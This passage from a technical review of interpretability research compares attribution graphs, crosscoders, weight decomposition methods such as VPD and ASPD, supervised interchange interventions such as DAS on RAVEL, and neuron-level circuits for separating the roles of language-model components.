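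To study a particular prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with these latents and draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible output tokens. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the graph's output matches the original model exactly. The researchers also hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their original values. This makes each direct effect linear:

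effect of latent s on latent t = a_s × w_st

The weight w_st covers every direct path between the two latents, including paths through attention heads. A latent's input is the sum of the effects that reach it. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so an algorithm removes the less important parts. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the remaining graph explains 20 percent less of the behaviour.

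### From "Digital" to "DAG"

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph shows three main steps:

1. Latents respond to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".
2. Attention heads carry information from these words to the last position, where other latents promote the right letter in each place: D first, A second and G third.
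3. Further latents combine the letters and promote "DA" and then "DAG" as the output.

The latents that promote "DA", "DAG", and "A" in second place are in layers 13 and above. They represent what the model is about to write, while the latents for "Analytics" represent a word it has read. Suppressing the latents for a word also suppressed those for its initial, and suppressing the latents for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those that promote "DA".

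Three latents were active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered in this prompt. In a passage about cameras, later layers might use the same latents for the word's meaning. That would make them candidates for kind (c), a role that changes with context. An attribution graph can represent both uses without splitting the latents, since their connections to later latents would differ between the two prompts.

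*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar separation in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One group of latents represented the concept of a capital, another promoted the names of capitals, and a third promoted "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents and those promoting "Austin", but hardly affected those promoting the names of capitals. Replacing the Texas latents with California latents from another prompt made the model answer "Sacramento".

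A rhyming couplet gave an even clearer case. Before starting the second line, the model activated latents for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. Separate latents promoted the token "rabbit" at the end. Steering the early latents changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. Planning the word and producing it therefore used different latents at different positions, although a list of related words might give both sets the label "rabbit".

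Like transcoders, ordinary SAEs have late latents that promote particular words. The graph's main advantage is that it connects these latents to the earlier ones that drive them.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

The researchers built the graphs from a replacement model, which may not reach the answer the same way the original does. Without error nodes, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence, which would have been easier to match. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a transcoder-based replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

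Error nodes restore the original output, but nobody can interpret them or trace their causes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for cross-layer transcoders, reached a replacement score of about 0.8, so roughly a fifth of the influence from the input to the output passed through error nodes. Using the library to train a transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. This is practical for a laboratory, but the model is far smaller than commercial models.

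Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph shows what information an attention head moves but not why the head attends to a particular token. In the acronym example, "National" appeared to have little influence on the answer. The researchers suspect that it acted mainly by changing the attention weights, which the graph does not cover.

Lindsey and colleagues also warn that a multi-step chain in the graph may not exist in the original model. Interventions help test the graph, but the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final output. They estimate that the graphs provide satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. According to Neuronpedia,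 an interpretability research platform, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since worked together to replicate and extend the method.

Cross-layer transcoders do not eliminate mixing either. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a latent that was active on "Michael Jordan" but responded more strongly to the word "synergy". They included it in the Michael Jordan group because it played the same role as the group's other latents in that prompt. The graph was still useful, but the latent was an example of kind (a).

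The Mixture of Decoders, a 2025 method, is designed to imitate an MLP layer more accurately by replacing it with many small linear layers, only a few of which are active on each token. These parts are larger than latents. A latent can add only multiples of one vector, while a small linear layer can change the direction of its output depending on the input. This makes accurate imitation easier but makes each part harder to describe by a single effect.

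### Sharing one dictionary across layers

A crosscoder combines activations from several layers into one set of latents and uses them to rebuild every layer:

z = sparse(Σ E_ℓᵀ x_ℓ + b)

x′_ℓ = D_ℓ z + c_ℓ

The sum covers all layers, and "sparse" keeps only the strongest latents active. E_ℓ and D_ℓ are the encoder and decoder for layer ℓ, and b and c_ℓ are constants. If a feature persists through the residual stream, one latent can represent it throughout, which would make it easier to follow a role from early to late layers.

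Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether crosscoder latents really use several layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 2B. They then set one layer's activations to zero in the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change in each latent, S_ℓ. From these changes they calculated

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / largest S_ℓ

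A score of 8 means a latent depends equally on all eight layers, and a score of 1 means it depends on only one. Suppose hiding one layer changes a latent by 80 percent, hiding another changes it by 40 percent, and hiding any one of the other six changes it by about 7 percent, or about 40 percent when those six changes are added up. The score is the sum of all the changes divided by the largest, which is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 2.

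Standard crosscoders averaged about 2. Their decoder vectors had similar lengths at all eight layers, which had made the latents appear to span them all. Most of the latents that a judge model could classify tracked surface patterns such as digits and punctuation.

Demou and colleagues made two changes to the crosscoder. They built the encoders and decoders for all layers from shared factors, and during training they hid each layer with a probability of 5 percent but required the crosscoder to reconstruct it. Functional coherence roughly doubled, but only when they combined the changes. The table shows other results for Gemma 2 2B. The concept detection score is the average F1 over six classification tasks.

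| Method | Reconstruction error | Concept detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each layer | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| Shared factors only | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Shared factors and hidden layers | 2.07 | 73.0 |

The version with shared factors alone detected concepts best, even though its latents still depended on about two layers, so the improvement in detection did not come from spanning more layers. Each method was trained only once.

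Greater coherence might even make roles harder to separate near the end of a model. If a direction represents a topic in the middle layers but an upcoming word in the last few, a single latent for both would have two roles. The study did not include the late layers needed to test this.

Other methods share or connect dictionaries without reading all the layers at once. Multi-layer SAEs apply one dictionary to each layer in turn, although their latents are often active at only one layer for a given token. Feature matching trains separate SAEs and then pairs similar latents. Demou and colleagues cite work using both methods that found features whose directions stayed almost the same over many consecutive layers. Similar directions help trace a feature, but they don't prove that later layers use it in the same way.

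RouteSAE uses a learned router to choose which layer's activation to pass to a shared SAE. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much the reconstructions changed the model's predictions. On the paper's scale, the change was about 350 to 400 for ReLU SAEs and below 150 for both RouteSAE and an ordinary TopK SAE, so most of RouteSAE's advantage over ReLU SAEs probably comes from the rule for choosing active latents. RouteSAE was slightly better than TopK, and choosing layers at random was worse than both.

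### Splitting the weights themselves

All the methods discussed so far train a second network to imitate the model. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's weights into parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, an early form of this approach from 2025, splits a model's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, runs the model with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The method takes a lot of compute because each component is as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute needed by splitting each weight matrix into small pieces and learning which pieces matter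 on each input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete language model with their method, VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how much of the direction v_c its input contains and outputs u_c scaled by that amount. The matrix Δ is the remainder. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that act on features in superposition.

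A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g on every token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. The loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the model's output when each m is chosen at random within its range |
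| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser searches for the most harmful values of m |
| Importance | Marking many subcomponents as important on a token |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | A large Δ |

The two reconstruction terms guard against decompositions that reproduce the model's output but don't reflect how the model works. For example, each training text could have its own invented component that, switched on alone, perfectly reproduces the model's output on that text. VPD often leaves supposedly unimportant components partly on, so the components invented for other texts would spoil the output.

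The frequency term directly penalizes mixing. If g is either 0 or 1, a subcomponent that is important on n tokens adds a penalty of about n × log₂(1 + n). Suppose two unrelated mechanisms are each needed on a separate set of 100 tokens. Their total penalty is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, if they share one subcomponent, and 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, if each has its own. The importance term is the same in both cases, so without the frequency term the loss would not favor separating them.

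### What VPD found in a small model

The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important on a given token. Of these, 92 were in the last layer, more than in any other, but a higher count is not in itself a sign of mixing.

In one test, the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after the input "< u , v". Removing one subcomponent from the last layer's MLP reduced this to 0.158. Removing one from the layer before reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, such as ")". These two late subcomponents therefore helped choose the type of bracket, while other parts of the model still recorded that something had to be closed.

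VPD also split attention heads by function. In layer 1 (counting from 0), one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together made several heads attend to the preceding tokens. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. Splitting heads this way suits polysemantic heads better than treating each head as a unit, because a head can have several functions, some of them shared with other heads.

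Some subcomponents still seemed to have two unrelated roles, despite the frequency term. They performed one role when their input pointed strongly along v_c and the other when it pointed in the opposite direction. In the second case, the subcomponent writes a negative multiple of u_c, so it can serve two mechanisms with opposite effects.

VPD avoided the feature splitting seen in SAEs. When the researchers made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. At first, VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders to preserve the model's predictions, but the two methods had different training objectives. When the researchers matched the objectives, VPD's clear lead disappeared. Its remaining advantage was that its results depended less on the evaluation objective.

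The decomposition is also only approximate. With just the important subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 percent of its training. A larger problem is that combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents could still completely change the output. In the adversarial test, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps to find harmful values of m, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition needs to withstand every such attack, but they expect a better one could withstand more.

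The explanation depends heavily on the choice of test. After "The princess lost", six subcomponents were enough to make the model predict "her". When an optimiser partly switched the other subcomponents back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A graph trained to withstand this had 150 subcomponents. The six gave a readable account of one path to the answer but left out the parts that suppress other answers. An attribution graph that keeps only the strongest paths could be incomplete in the same way.

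### Larger models and looser constraints

Two later methods try to make parameter decomposition practical for larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts. This would suit a study of one unit in a late layer with two suspected roles, as long as the texts included examples of both.

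Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed a different method, ASPD, which learns weight components and activation latents together. Each component is on only when its matching latent is active. The loss has two reconstruction terms:

loss = ‖Wx − Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c‖² + λ ‖R − R′‖²

Here g_c is 1 if component c is on and 0 otherwise. The first term compares the components' combined output with that of the original matrix. The second is the usual SAE error for R, an activation vector from the residual stream. ASPD checks the matrix's output directly, so unlike VPD, it does not have to backpropagate through all the later layers.

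Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a judge model four passages that activated one component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, layer 0 of 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 of 26 | Qwen3-8B, layer 17 of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
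| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD did no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. In Qwen, removing ASPD components chosen for their effect on one SAE latent was 6.7 times as specific to that latent as removing random components, but the figure for VPD was 0.9. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, and Bushnaq and colleagues had designed VPD to decompose a whole model. Still, the results suggest that VPD's success on a four-layer model may not carry over easily to larger ones.

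The transcoder results complicate the case for decomposing weights. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their kind of parameter decomposition. The transcoder did about as well as ASPD in the odd-one-out test on Qwen, and did better than ASPD at targeted edits on Gemma. The clearest benefit may therefore come from giving each part separate vectors for reading and writing, which transcoders already do.

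Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. In layer 7 of 12, one component in the first MLP matrix responded to news organisations such as NBC and Fox. It fed a component in the second matrix that wrote to features for news in general. An attention head in layer 8 directs attention away from a repeated name, and removing one query component and one key component from its weights suppressed this behaviour. Some components were broader than expected. For example, the researchers looked for a component for "the token after John" but found one for "the token after a name".

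ASPD reaches larger models partly by dropping two of VPD's requirements. Its components do not have to add up to the original weights, and its loss does not require the model to keep working when unused components are partly on. Cao and colleagues left these out because including them had mixed or harmful effects in tests. But these requirements are VPD's main protection against components that reproduce a matrix's output without matching the model's own mechanisms. There is therefore weaker evidence that ASPD's components are the parts the model uses, though they are easier to interpret and edit in larger models.

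## Can chosen tasks or attributes be separated with labelled data?

Researchers can often use labelled examples to separate attributes chosen in advance, and this usually works better than using SAE latents. Even the best methods leave some attributes entangled, though, and most results come from layers near the middle of a model.

A supervised method starts from a chosen attribute, such as the country a city is in, and searches for the part of the activation that encodes it. An SAE or a weight decomposition instead produces parts first, and someone then has to interpret them.

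### Copying part of an activation

The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the model on two prompts, called the base and the source. They copy part of an activation from the source run into the base run, let the base run continue, and see how the answer changes.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from such experiments. Suppose the base is "Paris is in the country of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". If the copied part carries a city's country and nothing else, the model should now answer "Japan". The same copy should make no difference to the base "People in Paris speak", which the model should still complete with "French". RAVEL covers five types of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, and scores each intervention in two ways:

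Cause = share of trials in which the chosen attribute takes the source's value

Iso = share of trials in which another attribute keeps its value, averaged over the other attributes

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. An intervention that does nothing scores about 0 percent on Cause and about 100 percent on Iso, or about 50 percent overall. Overall scores near 50 percent are therefore not evidence of separation.

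### Learning which part to copy

Copying individual entries of the vector may fail. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the model reads the country along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the language along (−0.8, 0.6). Positive readings mean France and French, and negative ones mean Japan and Japanese. The activation for Paris is then (−0.2, 1.4), and the activation for Tokyo is (0.2, −1.4).

| Copied from Tokyo to Paris | Result | Country reading | Language reading |
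|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 |
| First entry | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.24 | 0.68 |
| Second entry | (−0.2, −1.4) | −1.24 | −0.68 |
| Country direction | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |

Copying the first entry changes neither answer, while copying the second changes both. Only copying along the country direction changes the answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing the answer for its language.

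Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions. It learns k perpendicular directions r₁ to r_k, each of length one, and copies the source's readings along them:

h_new = h_base + Σ rᵢ (rᵢ · (h_source − h_base))

This amounts to rotating the vector and copying k of its new coordinates. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until the model gives the labelled answer, which is "Japan" in this case.

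Ordinary DAS rewards only a high Cause, so it may also copy the language. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-task version, which adds a penalty for changing the other attributes:

loss = loss on the chosen attribute + average loss on the other attributes

Differential binary masking (DBM) learns no new directions. It chooses among existing entries, giving each entry i a number mᵢ and mixing the two runs:

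new entry i = (1 − sᵢ) × base entry + sᵢ × source entry, where sᵢ = sigmoid(mᵢ / T)

The sigmoid function keeps sᵢ between 0 and 1. Training gradually lowers T, which pushes each sᵢ towards 0 or 1, and a penalty discourages copying many entries. The entries can also be SAE latents. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use for SAEBench, the SAE encodes the activations for both cities, the mask selects which of Tokyo's latents replace those of Paris, and the decoder turns the result back into an activation. The masks from which Hoang and colleagues obtained value-like latents selected thousands of latents for a city's country. Different countries may need different latents, but this is still many more than one latent per attribute.

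### The first RAVEL results

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, by intervening on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives overall scores, in percent, for entities and for prompts that the methods had not seen in training. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most.

| Method | Uses labelled interventions | New entities | New prompts |
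|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | No | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | No | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | No | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DBM | Yes | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Yes | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DBM | Yes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | Yes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE and PCA scores are no better than those from doing nothing. However, the SAE was at a disadvantage. It had 16,384 latents, the researchers trained it on only 100,000 sentences per entity type, and they selected latents with a linear classifier, which shows what a latent detects but not how it affects the model.

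Results for multi-task DAS also vary widely around the averages. For new cities, it had a Cause of 57 percent and an Iso of 90, compared with 73 and 51 for ordinary DAS, so it traded some control for better isolation. For new verbs, its Cause was only 9 percent and its Iso 90, because it had mostly learned to leave verbs alone.

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any of the supervised methods. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude were similarly entangled. Language and continent were easier to separate. If the model stores two attributes partly together, no choice of directions will separate them completely.

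Multi-task DAS could do well with about 4 percent of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, but for most attributes it worked best with larger subspaces, such as 512 or 2,048 dimensions. A subspace that takes up half the vector could have many other roles.

### Later results on the benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with SAEs fairer by using the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs and using DBM to select latents by their effect. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) later added a random subspace as a baseline and a new method, PSI. PSI learns directions as DAS does, but its targets come from the model's own answers instead of labels. The researcher only lists the possible answers and states which one should result from a copy.

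The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over its 26 layers, with the best layer in brackets. The answer should change in half the trials and stay the same in the rest.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 61 (62) | 50 (51) | 55 (55) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| DBM on SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
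| DBM on principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| DBM on the vector's own entries | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| PSI | 68 (80) | 54 (60) | 59 (64) |

DAS was best throughout, while SAE latents were generally no better than the vector's individual entries. Choosing latents by their effect therefore didn't remove the SAEs' disadvantage. But for country, even DAS averaged only 7 points more than a random subspace, so it was far from separating country cleanly at most layers.

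Reducing the known faults of SAEs may not help much to separate attributes. *C2R* (2026) added a training term that reduced both feature splitting and absorption in BatchTopK SAEs, but their RAVEL scores stayed about the same.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a more flexible supervised method that trains a second transformer to choose both the tokens and the directions to copy. In the 32-layer Llama3-8B, it averaged 84.7 over the five entity types, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. This asymmetric version can read an attribute at one token and write it at another. A variant that treated the two prompts symmetrically averaged 76.9, mainly because it did badly on verbs, though it did slightly better than the asymmetric version on cities.

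The best RAVEL results come from the middle of the model. In Llama2-7B, the country subspace already had a fairly high Cause score at layer 8, but its Iso score rose from about 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked. HyperDAS and multi-task DAS both peaked around layer 15 of Llama3-8B. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) chose layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B for the language attribute.

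Accuracy may decline after that point because the model has already moved the information it needs from the city's name to the position where it will answer, as it does with first letters in Gemma. An edit at the name then comes too late, so the decline doesn't show that late layers mix the attributes again. At layer 29, HyperDAS often selected punctuation as the place to intervene in structured prompts, though nobody had known the model to store attributes there.

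### Separating the right option from its letter

Multiple-choice questions are a better test for late layers, because the model has to turn a fact about the question into an output token. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the position of the correct option from the letter the model writes. This is close to mixing of kind (b).

Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels them K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Copying only the correct option's position from the source should make the model answer "A", the base's fourth label, while copying only the output letter should make it answer "D".

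In Gemma 2 2B, DAS got the expected answer for position in 77 percent of trials on average and 93 percent at the best layer. For the letter, it averaged 95 percent and reached 97 percent at the best layer. At layer 17 of 26, where the last third begins, Muratore and Mathis found that DAS scored 92 percent for position and PSI 90 percent with equal training.

The separation was less complete when both the position and the letters differed. On 44 such pairs, DAS gave the base's label at the source's position 77 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when the researchers copied the whole activation. It gave the source's letter 5 percent of the time. So one late activation carries both kinds of information, and a supervised method can largely separate them. These results concern directions in the residual stream and do not show whether individual neurons or heads mix the two.

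### Supervised dictionaries for choosing a name

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses labels to build a dictionary to compare directly with an SAE's. The model is GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and the example is the indirect-object task that Merullo and colleagues also studied. Three attributes describe a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to": the name that completes it (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

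The researchers gave every value of every attribute its own vector, which they calculated from averages:

u_Mary = average activation when the answer is Mary − average over all sentences

An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three vectors, one per attribute. To change the answer from Mary to John, they subtracted u_Mary and added u_John. They counted the edit as successful if the model made the same prediction as it did with an activation from a real sentence whose answer was John.

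An edit using the SAEs could remove or add two latents in total. The 2024 version concluded that SAEs controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. It also described how an SAE might learn only the stronger of two relevant features, or split a feature with two values into many latents with no clear meaning.

In the 2025 version, Makelov and colleagues also tested newer SAEs. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary, while the original type was still markedly worse. However, the test conditions favoured the SAEs considerably. The researchers trained them on sentences from the task itself, and the SAEs did best when a search chose the latents for each edit by comparing the activation with the desired one. SAEs of the original type did even worse when trained on general text.

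This study reaches the late layers, since the heads that copy the name to the output are in layers 9 to 11, counting from 0. At head 0 in layer 10, the query vector carried all three attributes. The researchers edited groups of heads with the same function, so the results do not show how well they could separate the attributes at that head alone.

### Finding only what was labelled

A high isolation score covers only the attributes the researchers chose to test. RAVEL tests six attributes of cities, so if the country subspace also affected the tone of a sentence, RAVEL would not detect it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that imposing the attributes is a central limitation of their approach.

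Their main reply is that one can test whether the labels leave out anything important. When they replaced activations with the sum of the labelled vectors, the model could still do the task. They had also taken the three attributes from earlier research on how GPT-2 Small chooses the name, and the alternatives they tried worked no better. This evidence supports the labels for that task, but not for other text on which the same heads are active.

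Labels can also record the correct answer instead of the model's own. Muratore and Mathis compared the two kinds of label on school science questions at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. On 111 pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, a subspace trained on the model's answers transferred the model's mistaken answer 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for one trained on the correct answers. PSI therefore removes one source of bias, but someone still has to decide which answers to look for.

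### Creating a handle the model does not use

A more serious objection is that the search may find a direction that changes the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge this risk for interchange interventions. An activation with just two entries can show how this could happen.

Suppose the first entry is 1 for France and −1 for Japan, but later layers don't use it. The second entry is always 0 on real text, although a negative value would make the model output "Japan". The base is (1, 0) and the source is (−1, 0). Copying the source's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) into the base gives (0, −1), and the answer changes to "Japan". The experiment succeeds although neither entry normally determines the answer. The copied component comes from a real source, but the model never produces the complete vector on real text.

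Copying the whole source activation would reveal this case, because (−1, 0) leaves the answer unchanged. In the multiple-choice task, copying the whole activation at Gemma's best layer transferred the letter in every trial, which shows that this location affects the answer. It doesn't show which subspace within the activation the model uses.

More flexible methods carry a greater risk of scoring well without isolating the attribute. Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS could score about 94 percent by copying from one source token into most of the base prompt's tokens, but then failed when they required it to match tokens one to one. They added a penalty for one-to-many matches, but when they made it too strong, the method blended many tokens' activations instead and failed the same test. They also hid from the method which attribute the base prompt asked about, since it could otherwise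 limit its interventions to cases where a change would be rewarded. Muratore and Mathis kept to linear subspaces because a more flexible mapping makes success less informative.

Mueller and colleagues looked in Gemma 2 2B for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. DAS reached only 35 percent at its best layer, compared with 26 percent for a random subspace. Evidently, DAS cannot always create a subspace that controls the variable researchers propose, although it might for some variables.

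Testing a learned subspace under new conditions gives stronger evidence. Muratore and Mathis trained position subspaces on questions with capital letters as labels, then froze them. With lower-case labels, the subspaces transferred the position in every trial. They also worked in 92 to 96 percent of trials when the source used digits and the base used capitals, which would be unlikely if they only made the model produce particular letters. When the base used digits, they worked in only 45 to 49 percent of trials. The model answered 95 percent of such questions correctly, so it must rely partly on something outside the subspace to answer them.

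## Do individual neurons need disentangling at all?

Researchers can describe the roles of many individual neurons without first training a second network to separate them. Four works from 2026 support this, contrary to the view that had guided the field since 2023. Their strongest evidence is that a neuron usually adds one concept to the residual stream. The evidence about what makes a neuron fire is weaker, and estimates of how many neurons have a single role depend on what counts as one role.

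The older view rested on two results. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in its one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, revisits both results in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and argues that the field misread the evidence.

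### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers replaced neurons with SAE latents partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that much of this size came from how earlier studies built the circuits.

They tested subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers kept a chosen set of units, C, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and calculated two scores:

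faithfulness = (m with only C − m with no units) / (m in the intact model − m with no units)

completeness = (m without C − m with no units) / (m in the intact model − m with no units)

Here "no units" means that every unit is set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it helps with the task. If m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with no units, 4.6 with only the circuit and 1.4 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

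Earlier comparisons treated each entry of an MLP layer's output as a neuron, but those entries, like the residual stream's, have no special meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the activations a instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

The other change concerned how to choose the units. The researchers scored each one by comparing the original sentence with a version in which the subject's number was different:

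score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × gradient of m

RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model in which the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of each MLP's nonlinearity are fixed. It needs one backward pass, while the older method needed ten in this set-up. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the remaining gap between neurons and the Llama Scope SAEs closed. Results from Gemma 2 2B and 9B were in the same direction.

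A neuron circuit also needs no error nodes, because neurons are parts of the model, not an approximation of it. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers repeated the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

Small circuits do not rule out any of the three kinds of mixing. Each of the 200 neurons could serve another function in text where the model is not predicting a verb, and a test of agreement alone would not reveal it. The result does weaken the practical case for SAEs, because SAE circuits were no longer smaller than neuron circuits on this task.

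### Messy late layers in an image model

The best-known examples of mixed neurons came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Its last layer looked especially mixed, because researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. This seemed to show that a network becomes more tangled towards its output, long before the debate about late layers in language models.

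Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. He concludes that flaws in the original architecture made the late layers "overflow", and that weak interpretability tools made them look even less coherent.

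Cammarata trained the improved model at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300 and found it broadly interpretable at all of them. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the smaller versions should have been harder to interpret. Instead, they used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, made unrelated features share dimensions when they had too few.

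Cammarata also withdraws an earlier interpretation of a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. They had thought it showed superposition because a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature across neurons and then recovers it.

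This is good evidence that late layers can look mixed because of how a network learned, even when it has enough neurons. But it covers only kind (a), in which a unit fires on unrelated inputs, and only one image classifier. The last layer of such a model sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, while a language model's late layers choose among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The architectural result suggests a cause to look for in language models, but it doesn't establish that their late layers are clean.

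### How one neuron comes to have several triggers

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related, and may then extend from that to other things. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The first and last triggers look unrelated, but "diy" connects them.

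He similarly interprets InceptionV1's famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts, which both contain a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. His explanation doesn't change what triggers the neuron, only whether those triggers count as unrelated.

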